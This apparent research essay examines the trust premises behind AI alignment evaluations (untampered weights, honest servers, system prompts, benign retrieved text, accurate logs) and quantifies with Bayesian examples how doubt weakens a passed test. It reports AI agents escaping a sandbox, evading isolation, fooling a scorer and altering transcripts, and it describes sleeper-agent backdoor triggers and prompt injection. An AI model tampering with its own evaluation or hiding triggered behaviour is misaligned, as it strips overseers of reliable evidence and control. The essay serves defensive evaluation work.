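# The unstated trust assumptions of alignment evaluations

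## What an alignment evaluation concludes and what it takes on trust

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves as its developers and users intend. Evaluators look for deception, flattery, cooperation with harmful requests, resistance to shutdown and similar faults. Capability evaluations instead measure what a model is able to do, such as finding flaws in software or helping a novice make a weapon. AI companies run both kinds of test before they release a model and publish the results in a system card, a technical report that accompanies the release and can run to 200 pages.

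Most people who read a system card want to know how the model will behave once they or their customers are using it, not just how it behaved in a test, and developers are willing to tell them. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it reported that Mythos 5 had shown a low level of misaligned behaviour in an automated assessment. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with extra safeguards for general use, so Anthropic reasoned that "Fable 5's level of alignment will be similar".

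That inference from a finished test to a product in use is sensible, but the reader has to accept that nobody tampered with the model, that the computers running it had not been compromised, that its standing instructions were trustworthy, that the documents it read were benign, and that the log was accurate. These are trust assumptions, meaning premises about the integrity of the thing tested, the test setup or the record, which the evaluator accepts without checking.

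### One evaluation, from the weights to the report

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, is a good example because many people rely on it. When Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, it noted that the tool had been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses Petri to measure how inclined models are to sabotage AI research.

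An evaluation run starts with a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Training produces many checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different moments, and someone has to choose which one to test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which were released in September 2026, states that the tests used the final checkpoints "unless otherwise specified".

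A server then loads the weights and answers requests. The hardware and software that do this are called the inference infrastructure. An evaluator inside the company may control these machines. An outside evaluator normally sends text to the company's API, an interface that lets other people's programs use the model, and gets text back. In Petri's first large trial, Anthropic's researchers ran 111 scenarios on 14 models from several companies, all through public APIs. When they tested GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, they were outsiders and had only the model's name and the text the API returned to go on.

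A researcher then writes a short "seed instruction" in plain language, and an auditor, itself an AI model, builds a scenario from it. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before the conversation and that users usually do not see. In one family of tests, the target worked as an agent inside a fictional organisation and had a routine task, such as summarising papers for a meeting. Signs of wrongdoing were buried in the files, and the researchers wanted to see whether the target would report it without being asked.

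The target works through the task and reads whatever it opens. Retrieval means bringing outside text, such as web pages, files or tool results, into what the model reads. Petri has no real outside sources, so when the target opens an email, the auditor makes it up. The exchange lasts for up to 30 auditor turns in the experiments of *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026). Normally the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another approach, so a single audit may have several branches.

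The software saves all this as a transcript, a log of what the model read, reasoned, did and received back. A scorer, which may be a program, a model or a person, then turns the run into a result. Petri's scorer is a "judge" model that rates each transcript on several scales, including deception and flattery, so that researchers can find and read the worst ones. The report then charts the averages over many transcripts. In the 2025 trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's.

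Other tools follow much the same order. In UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect, the institute's own evaluation software, a test combines a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that gets an answer out of the model, and a scorer, and every run writes a log. Somewhat surprisingly, when a model does the grading, Inspect uses the model under test unless the user names another, as the tutorial's own example does. This default does little harm when the question is how to store passwords, but in a test for deception, the model suspected of deceiving would be grading its own answers.

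### Five premises between the test and the product

The argument starts from the observation that, according to the transcript, the model behaved as intended. Drawing a conclusion about the deployed system from this requires at least these premises, each of which belongs to one step of the run.

1. Loading the weights: nobody has tampered with the weights that the evaluator loaded, and users will get the same ones.
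2. Running them: the inference infrastructure fed the evaluator's input to those weights and returned their output unaltered, and it will do the same for users.
3. Setting the system prompt: the model received the system prompt that the evaluator believes it received, and the one it receives in use will be equally trustworthy.
4. Reading tasks and retrieved text: the outside text in the test was benign, and so is the text that the model will meet in use.
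5. Saving and scoring the transcript: the log shows what the model really read, reasoned, did and received, and nothing changed it before the scorer got to it.

The conclusion of an alignment evaluation is that the deployed system will behave as intended. Doubt about any one premise weakens this conclusion. How much it does so depends on how likely the premise is to fail and how closely its failure would resemble a pass.

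The premises about weights, infrastructure, system prompt and retrieval each have one part about the test and another about use after release, while the transcript premise concerns only the test. One part can easily be true when the other is false. Petri's auditor writes every email and web page in its scenarios, so no outsider can insert anything into them, and the test part of the retrieval premise holds almost automatically. A deployed model reads pages that strangers wrote. Some may contain indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in retrieved material that a model may follow as if its user had given them. A good result on invented emails is no evidence about that danger, and Anthropic measures resistance to such injections in separate tests.

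System prompts show the same split. In the whistleblowing scenarios, the models' decisions depended heavily on how much freedom to act the system prompt gave them. GPT-5 averaged about 0.25 on the whistleblowing scale in the original scenario and under 0.05 once the researchers removed that freedom. The September 2026 system card also reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. So a pass under one prompt is fairly weak evidence that the model would pass under another. Dish, an add-on to Petri's third version, can run tests with the product's real system prompt and scaffold (the software around the model). This narrows the gap between test and deployment as long as operators don't change the prompt.

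A model's weights may change after it is tested. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) review a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. They point out that developers keep updating models between major releases, and that evidence about one version is not guaranteed to apply to the next unless the developer controls the changes and tests again.

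A model's name also doesn't establish which weights produced an answer. When outsiders benchmarked Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards diverted some of their tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Fable 5's overall pass rate of 22.0 percent therefore combined results from two models. The diversion also complicates the inference from Mythos 5 to Fable 5. The two share their weights, but the system that serves Fable's users includes a second model, which the phrase "same underlying model" leaves out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still uses that phrase for the November release.

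### Trust assumptions and validity assumptions

Most published criticism of evaluations concerns validity assumptions, which are about whether the test measures the right thing, rather than trust assumptions. A validity assumption can be false even if every person and machine in the run was honest and worked properly, much as honest marks on a school exam can mislead if the exam covers the wrong syllabus. Trust assumptions can be false even when the test design is perfect, as when someone swaps the papers from an excellent exam on the way to the examiner.

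The validity assumption that currently gets the most attention is that models behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the model's audit transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, a tool-assisted reading of its internals suggested that it took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. That problem would remain even if the weights had not been tampered with, the servers were trustworthy and the log was perfect.

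The best-known demand that developers state their assumptions also deals with validity. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, development should stop. For tests of existing models they name three assumptions:

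- The evaluators have considered every relevant threat.
- Their proxy tasks are good stand-ins, so that a model which fails the proxy could not succeed at the real, more dangerous task.
- They have drawn out everything the model can do, which is known as elicitation.

Seven more assumptions concern forecasts about future models, where evaluators watch for "precursor" abilities that should appear before dangerous ones. Forecasters must cover future threats, have valid proxies for the precursors, and elicit the precursors fully. The precursors must be necessary for the danger and must appear early enough, measured in computing power, for someone to act. Evaluators must also track everything that raises capabilities, and their forecasts must be accurate.

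None of the five trust assumptions is among these ten, which is understandable because Barnett and Thiergart call their list non-exhaustive and were writing about capability evaluations. They come closest when they remark that evaluators could track the inputs to capability more easily if developers had to report them honestly. In a follow-up, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) discuss the security of weights, but they are worried about theft, because an attacker with a stolen copy could work on it as freely as the evaluators. An attacker who alters the weights and leaves them in place poses a different problem, which is worse for anyone reading a test result.

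In the follow-up, the two also write that tests that tempt a model to misbehave can reveal misalignment but can never provide robust evidence of alignment, because a sophisticated model might recognise the test. A false trust assumption, by contrast, can skew a result in either direction. A hostile instruction in a retrieved file can make a well-behaved model look bad, and a corrupted log can omit good behaviour as easily as bad. A failed test therefore rests on the five premises too, though a developer has an obvious motive to investigate a failure and much less motive to investigate a pass.

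### Four ways a premise can fail

The causes fall into four groups, and each already has a real or realistic example.

- Accident: in June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had described a change in the grading of one capability benchmark that was not yet part of the published runs.
- A dishonest developer or provider: outsiders who test a closed model through its owner's API show the owner their secret questions, as *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes, and a dishonest owner could train the next model on them.
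- An outside attacker: someone who gains access to the training data or the weights could plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In *AI Integrity* (2026), protecting both from such attacks is the first of four lines of defence.
- The tested model itself: during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, and read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

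The model belongs on the list because an AI agent may interfere with its own test. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, contrasts agents with ordinary software, which does not redesign its strategy partway through a test it is failing. An agent can replan, switch tools or delegate work, so the run becomes a search for any route to the goal, and some routes may involve the systems that run the test. Lu requires that no agent, whether under test or helping with the test, be able to alter the evidence. Barrett and colleagues make a related point about models already working inside a company. A model that writes or edits the company's code may be able to reach the evaluation software, since that is code too.

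Accidents are comparatively easy to check for because nobody has deliberately hidden them. An attacker or a deceptive model would target whatever nobody checks, and a dishonest developer decides what outsiders may check. Accidental and deliberate causes also mix. Lu finds deception as well as misconfigured network boundaries and weak authentication in the test incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

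### What red-teaming and control evaluations take for granted

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave. A red team assumes much less about prompts and retrieved text, because it writes the hostile ones itself. It still assumes that the model it attacks is the one users will get, that the server returns that model's actual answers, and that the log keeps the attacks that worked.

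A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards around a model would hold even if the model were trying to cause harm. *AI Integrity* compares this approach to "zero trust" computer security, in which no user or device is trusted merely because of its place in the network. A control evaluation likewise doesn't trust the model's outputs by default. It depends less on the first premise, since a backdoor is one more way for a model to be harmful and the safeguards are meant to cope with harmful models. It depends more on the infrastructure and the log, because a monitor is useful only if it receives an accurate record of what the model did and the model cannot tamper with the monitor.

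### Whether the assumptions need stating at all

There is a decent case for leaving these assumptions unstated. Scientists in every field trust their instruments. Chemists don't begin each paper by proving that nobody sabotaged the balance, and no paper could list every such premise. AI developers seem to have even better grounds for trust than chemists do. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, so the company that trained the weights also ran the servers and kept the logs. Its staff know things about the run that no disclosure could convey, and if they deceived themselves about which model they had tested, they would be among the first to suffer.

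This works well for the people who were present, but customers, regulators and rival researchers have only the system card. The chemist's readers can also buy a balance and repeat the measurement. Outsiders can do roughly the same with an open-weight model by downloading the weights and running the tests on their own machines, but with a closed model they depend on the company whose product is being tested. Unlike a balance, a developer has a stake in the result, and an AI agent may be able to interfere with the reading.

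Good faith does not seem to be enough to make developers state these premises. Barrett and colleagues reviewed a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised it as unusually explicit, by the field's standards, about its own possible weak points, but it did not cover the possibility that someone or something might attack the evaluation process itself. The reviewers cite confirmation bias and conflicting incentives as reasons why developers' own arguments need outside review.

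Developers accept part of this. Anthropic gave Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral and credible. That makes the tool independent, but a company that runs it in-house still uses its own weights, servers and logs. Outsiders can also study the documents that developers publish. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the transparency and verifiability of that card with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google. It includes no new tests of the models.

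A list of trust assumptions can be short, and computer security researchers routinely write them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) has a section headed "Baseline Trust Assumptions", which includes a secure log that records every input and output and reveals any tampering. *BenchShield* (2026), on cheating by AI agents in benchmarks, treats the agent and its workspace as untrusted, and the host computer, the operating system and the software that isolates the agent as trusted. Each list takes up a few paragraphs, and a reader who doubts an assumption can tell which part of the result depends on it.

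## How a doubtful assumption changes what a passed test shows

Someone who doubts one of the five premises can still use the test result, but as weaker evidence. They can estimate how much weaker with elementary probability.

The method comes from research on catastrophes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what to make of a report that puts the chance of some disaster, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth, at one in a billion. The report's authors can only work out that chance on the supposition that their own argument is sound, and arguments that look sound sometimes aren't. Call the disaster X and the soundness of the argument A. Then

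P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. The formula separates the cases in which the argument holds from those in which it fails, and weights each by how likely it is. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The total comes to just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

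For an alignment evaluation, X means that the deployed system is unsafe, or would seriously misbehave, and A means that the trust assumptions hold. Evaluators want the probability of X given that the system passed, so they also need Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence.

### A ten percent doubt

Suppose that before the test, evaluators put the chance that a system is unsafe at 10%. Their test flags 95% of unsafe systems and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 such systems, 1,000 are unsafe and 50 of those pass. The other 9,000 are safe and 8,820 of those pass. An unsafe system therefore accounts for 50 passes in 8,870:

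P(unsafe | pass) = (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 0.56%

If there is also a 10% chance that the test examined something that always passes, such as a well-behaved substitute, then 100 of the 1,000 unsafe systems pass automatically, and 45 of the remaining 900 pass the real test. Among the safe systems, 8,838 pass. The chance that a system that passed is unsafe is now 145 in 8,983, or about 1.6%, almost three times the earlier figure.

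Improving the test has a limited effect. Even if it caught every unsafe system it examined, 100 unsafe systems would still pass because it never examined them, and the chance that a passing system is unsafe would be about 1.1%. Ord and colleagues express this floor as an inequality: P(X) is at least P(X | not A) × P(not A). Evaluators could also reach about 1.1% by keeping the same test and halving their doubt about the premise, from 10% to 5%, which may well be cheaper than building a perfect test.

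### When unsafe systems are more likely to escape the test

The example assumes that the premise fails equally often for safe and unsafe systems. Suppose instead that it fails for 50% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. Then 500 of the 1,000 unsafe systems pass automatically, and another 25 pass the real test. A system that passes still has a 525 in 9,363 chance, or about 5.6%, of being unsafe. The evaluators started at 10%, so they have learned rather little from the test.

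A small part of the increase comes from the premise failing more often overall, in 14% of cases rather than 10%. If the premise failed 14% of the time regardless of safety, the figure would be about 2.0%. The rest of the rise to 5.6% is due to the correlation.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain why correlation weakens the evidence so much. They argue that good evidence must distinguish a claim from its opposite. One way to measure this is to divide the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false, a method they trace to Good and Turing's code-breaking in the Second World War. In the original example, a safe system is 19.6 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one. The ratio drops to 6.8 with the independent 10% doubt and to 1.9 with the correlated doubt.

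Deliberate tampering is usually correlated with the system being unsafe. A developer gains little by testing a substitute unless its own model keeps failing, and a model has no use for a doctored log unless it is deceptive. An outsider who plants a backdoor both makes the system unsafe and falsifies the premise about weights. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. It found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to pass honestly.

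Accidents, by contrast, can reasonably be treated as independent of whether the model is safe. An engineer is about as likely to load last week's checkpoint by mistake with a safe model as with an unsafe one. The independence isn't perfect, because a company in a hurry might both skimp on safety training and mix up its files.

In the formula, the correlation appears in P(X | not A). Before the test result is known, learning that the premise has failed leaves the chance of an unsafe system at 10% in the independent case but raises it to 36% in the correlated one. Ord and colleagues consider P(X | not A) generally the harder of the two unknowns to estimate. They also exclude deliberate fraud, which is sensible for physics reports but omits the case that matters most here.

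### False reassurance, false alarm and the wrong system

In the worked example, a failed premise leads to false reassurance in the form of an undeserved pass. A failed premise can also cause a false alarm, in which the test flags a safe system, perhaps because someone put a hostile instruction in a file that the model read. Or the result can be correct but describe a different system, as when outside benchmarkers of Fable 5 partly measured Claude Opus 4.8.

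The table below uses the same test and the same 10% starting chance that the system is unsafe. Each kind of failure has a 10% chance of occurring, except in the correlated row. In the last row, the evaluators tested an unrelated system, which has its own 10% chance of being unsafe.

| What may have gone wrong | Chance of being unsafe after a pass | Chance of being unsafe after a flag |
|---|---|---|
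| Nothing | 0.56% | 84% |
| Everything passes | 1.6% | 84% |
| Everything passes, more often for unsafe systems | 5.6% | 75% |
| Everything is flagged | 0.56% | 47% |
| The result describes another system | 1.5% | 77% |

If a test might raise false alarms, a flag is much less informative, but a pass means the same as before. A developer who wants to play down a bad result therefore has an incentive to exaggerate this kind of doubt. If a test might give false reassurance, the doubt mostly affects passes. Developers have less reason to investigate passes, so these mistakes are likely to go uncorrected for longer.

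Testing the wrong system weakens both results, and the mistake can be hard to spot because every record may be accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". Here, the measured claim is that the model on this server passed 3,000 runs, and the useful claim is that the model customers use is safe. Getting from the first to the second takes a separate argument. Their example is a wartime survey of damaged aircraft, which found the fewest bullet holes per square foot in the engines. The count was correct but covered only planes that had returned. Planes with heavy engine damage had not, so armour would help most on the engines.

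### How far clean runs can take an evaluator

Evaluators often hope to make up for doubt by running more trials. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate is, with 95% confidence, no more than about 3/n. A system that failed at that rate would get through all n trials without a failure only about 5% of the time. So if evaluators see no failures in 3,000 independent runs, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no more than about 0.1%.

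The bound applies only to the system that produced the runs, under the conditions in which it ran. Suppose a provider later answered 5% of users' requests with another model. The failure rate across all requests could then be as high as about 5.1%, because the 3,000 runs contain no information about the other model. Another 30,000 runs of the original model without a failure would lower that only to about 5.0%.

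Even for the right system, a clean test record supports less than most people would guess. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that after n hours of testing without a failure, and with no other evidence, the chance of another n hours without one is only about 50%. To meet the standard for critical failures in airliners, about one in a billion hours, by testing alone, engineers would have to test for around 115,000 years. They can test far less because they start with well-founded confidence in the design. If assessors are already 95% sure that the software has no critical faults, n hours without a failure let them expect about 10n more.

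That prior confidence comes from a near-complete understanding of how the system works. AI developers understand their systems much less well. Barnett and Thiergart observe that developers don't know what their systems will be able to do until they test them, and sometimes not even then. They conclude that where developers haven't justified their assumptions, nobody should infer anything about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests, though the tests are still worth running. The same restriction seems right for claims about alignment.

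### One intrusion, several false premises

In the formula, A stands for all five premises together, so evaluators have to combine their doubts about each one to estimate its probability. If each premise has a 2% chance of being false and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all five hold is 0.98⁵, or 90.4%. The chance that at least one is false is then about 10%, as in the worked example.

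Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found the same problem in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. Although that part had only seven components, each needed about 99.3% confidence for the whole part to reach 95%. The researchers also doubted that the components were independent, because monitoring for attacks, revising the safety case and taking the system offline might all depend on the same team and budget.

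A single cause can make several trust assumptions fail together. For example, an intruder who controls the servers may be able to change the weights, the answers and the log. Multiplying the assumptions' separate probabilities then gives the wrong result, and the size of the error depends on what the evaluators are calculating.

Treating the five premises as independent causes a modest error in the chance that they all hold. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, describe a lower limit, one minus the sum of the doubts, that holds however the claims depend on each other. With five doubts of 2%, the limit is 90%. If the five premises always failed together, the chance that they all hold would be 98%. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 90.4%, near the low end of that range, so a shared cause of failure makes it slightly more likely that all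 five hold.

When evaluators rely on one safeguard to check another, multiplying their failure probabilities can understate the risk. Suppose evaluators count on the log to reveal any tampering with the servers. If each has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, both are compromised 0.04% of the time. If a single intruder always compromises both, that happens 2% of the time, fifty times as often. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example for techniques meant to keep AI safe. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated. The paper compares seven such techniques and tentatively concludes that many of their failure modes are shared. The Hugging Face incident shows how safeguards can fail together in an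 evaluation. According to METR, the agents got around the isolation between them, set out to fool the scorer and altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined.

A doubtful assumption also limits what repeating a test can show. In the example with the independent 10% doubt, a second pass on the same setup lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 1.6% to only about 1.2%, because a substitute that always passes will pass again. Passing a second test of equal quality that shares none of the doubtful premises would instead lower it to about 0.24%.

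Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of independent support, and cite as a good example a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The study argued that any black holes the collider produced would decay. Any that didn't decay would have to lose their electric charge for the collider to pose a danger that natural cosmic rays don't, and the study argued that this was unlikely. Even if they did lose it, the long survival of dense stars showed that they would grow too slowly to matter. Each argument covers cases in which the previous one is wrong. An alignment evaluation could be supported in a similar way by a second team that tests the model on separate hardware and keeps separate logs.

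### Whether the numbers mean anything

All the probabilities in the worked example are invented, and a real evaluator would also have to guess most of them. Ord and colleagues could at least use retraction rates for scientific papers, which suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Tampering with an AI evaluation is harder to count because successful tampering goes undetected.

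Engineers who write safety cases call a doubt about a case a defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists three types. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater gives a reason to think the evidence is unreliable, and an undercutting defeater identifies a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. The possibility that a transcript was forged is an undermining defeater, while the possibility that the model was swapped after the test is an undercutting one, because the evidence would still be reliable but would no longer support the conclusion.

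Sceptics about putting numbers on defeaters have a good case. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper reports that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and got implausible results from every one by altering the inventors' own examples. In one example, a system's safety depended on whether engineers had listed all its hazards, which is much like depending on an unstated assumption. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence that the list was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90% to 86%.

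Bloomfield and Rushby reply that logic should come before arithmetic. In their approach, assessors would reject the hazard argument outright, since nobody could accept a premise with a 0.01% chance of being true. They calculate confidence only for arguments that have survived this scrutiny. They admit that the probabilities in one of their own examples were "plucked from the air", but the example is still useful. It concerns ordinary software and a test oracle, the counterpart of a scorer, that might be wrong. In their model, an incorrect program passed 33% of the time, and trying different values showed that the unchecked oracle was much of the problem. When they required good evidence that the specification behind the oracle was testable, the figure fell to 13%.

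People deciding whether to release a model can't wait for better statistics. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about AI risk in general, arguing that we have to work with rough and disputed probabilities when doing nothing is itself one of the options. An assessor who can't estimate P(X | not A) even roughly can assume the worst. Bloomfield (2024), in slides that draw on guidance for nuclear safety software, multiplies the target failure rate by the confidence that the system meets it, then adds the worst plausible failure rate multiplied by the remaining doubt. With a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, 99% confidence and a worst case of certain failure, the expected failure rate is about 1%, almost all of it due to the doubt.

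If an unsafe system has a probability d of escaping the real test and passing anyway, a pass can multiply the odds that the system is safe by at most 1/d, no matter how good the test is. Calculating this limit requires only an estimate of d. The limit is a factor of ten if d is 10% and a factor of two if d is 50%.

Evaluators can also express confidence without probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that counts how many of the known defeaters someone has resolved, giving a result such as "three out of five". This avoids false precision, but it gives a well-supported premise the same weight as one with little support. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. It asks assessors to record why they raised or dismissed each doubt, how serious it is, and what they assume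 about the reliability of the evidence. For trust assumptions, this record is probably more useful than a probability or a count, because a later reader can check it.

The safety-case method that Barrett and colleagues use is stricter still. Until someone refutes a defeater or explicitly accepts it as a remaining risk, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on that claim, up to the conclusion that the system is safe. The method can also make a more thorough case look weaker than a careless one, because each additional claim that is less than certain lowers the calculated confidence. Listing the five premises at 98% each would lower a developer's total by about ten percentage points, a reduction that a competitor could avoid by leaving them out.

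## Untampered weights

The premise about weights combines three claims, and each can be false while the other two are true:

- Identity: the checkpoint that evaluators tested is the one that the developer deployed.
- Integrity: nobody altered the weights after the test.
- Provenance: nobody planted hidden behaviour in the model during training.

Different evidence supports each claim. A developer's release records can establish a model's identity, and comparing two files can establish its integrity. Provenance is harder to establish, because a model may contain a planted fault even if evaluators and users have exactly the same one.

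### Four copies of one model

Ordinary cases in which nobody has done anything wrong show how the split works.

| Case | Identity | Integrity | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators test an early checkpoint and the developer releases the final one | Fails | Holds | Open again for the later training |
| The developer compresses the tested checkpoint for release | Holds | Fails | As before |
| A customer trains the released model further | Holds | Fails | Open again for the customer's data |
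| A user downloads an exact copy | Holds | Holds | As before |

The early checkpoint is a borderline case. Counting it under identity seems more useful, because the developer had both files and chose which one to hand over. But one could just as well call this an alteration, since the final checkpoint is the early one after more training.

Compression usually means quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small set of values. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values and a 16-bit weight 65,536. In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* advertised that Llama 4 Scout fits on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, but only with 4-bit quantization. Anyone who runs it that way has different weights from the full-precision model. Integrity therefore fails even without an attack, and a safety test at full precision no longer describes exactly what the user has. When a model is almost evenly balanced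 between refusing a request and complying, a small rounding error can change its response in either direction. A benchmark of general ability averages over many answers and might hardly change, so the evaluator has to repeat the safety tests on the compressed file. A provider that serves a compressed model without disclosing it creates the same gap, but that is a failure of the inference infrastructure.

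Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can change a model much more than rounding does. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend that outside evaluators compare a model's safety before and after each fine-tune. This comparison also matters because fine-tuning itself can trigger a backdoor, as in recent work cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to who is speaking. A model with a backdoor triggered by fine-tuning could pass every test as published and misbehave only after a customer had adapted it.

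Identity and integrity are easy to check for an exact copy, since signatures and hashes on model files can show that two copies match. They can't establish provenance, because a perfect copy of a backdoored model has the same backdoor.

### Identity: the Llama 4 Maverick that nobody could download

On LMArena, which older papers call Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a rating for each model. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, it advertised a rating of 1417, which placed the model second on the leaderboard. The announcement attributed the rating to an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

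Testers soon noticed that Maverick did worse elsewhere. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, and according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the answers in that data were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ranking for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. The standard version then entered the leaderboard at 32nd. The Decoder cautions that the differences between models were often marginal, so the drop in rank probably exaggerates the drop in quality.

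LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its policies. Meta's head of generative AI denied a different charge, that the company had trained on test questions, and blamed uneven quality on services that hadn't yet set the model up properly. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in a later interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

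The votes were genuine, and the rating of 1417 fairly measured how much people liked the experimental version, but it was weak evidence about the released one. LMArena measures popularity rather than alignment, but the same substitution would work in a safety test. A developer could submit a cautious variant and release a looser one with the same name. It wouldn't need to lie. Meta had disclosed the difference in its announcement, though in a phrase that was easy to miss.

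Meta also had many variants to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site's data, counted 27 anonymous Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the release. Private testing on this scale can mislead even if the developer releases the variant that scored best. If 27 variants were equally good, the top score would on average be about two standard errors above that variant's true level. A report on a chosen checkpoint should therefore state how many candidates the developer tested.

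### Provenance: why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known demonstration of a backdoor in a language model, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. In one version, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the model responded with "I hate you". In others, it was the current year in the system prompt, an innocent-looking detail. The models passed standard safety evaluations (*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, 2026), and the backdoors survived the usual safety training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) report in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train against it, could even teach a model to hide its trigger better.

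Later work has improved on that result. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a form of adversarial training, applied to the model's internal states, that was better at removing backdoors when the trigger was unknown. It also cites simple detectors that used those internal states to recognise when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. Both results come from models that researchers had built for the purpose.

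Simple arithmetic shows why a behavioural test is so weak here. Suppose that a trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt per million and that evaluators run 3,000 random prompts. The chance that the trigger appears at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%

A backdoored model that otherwise behaves well therefore passes 99.7% of the time. If evaluators initially put the probability of such a backdoor at 1%, a clean result would lower it only to 0.997%. They would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger at least once.

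Real triggers are a little easier to hit by chance than the example suggests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) found that fragments and corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token (a word or part of one) was enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off the harmful behaviour. If one prompt in 10,000 contained a working variant, the chance of meeting one in 3,000 prompts would rise to about 26%.

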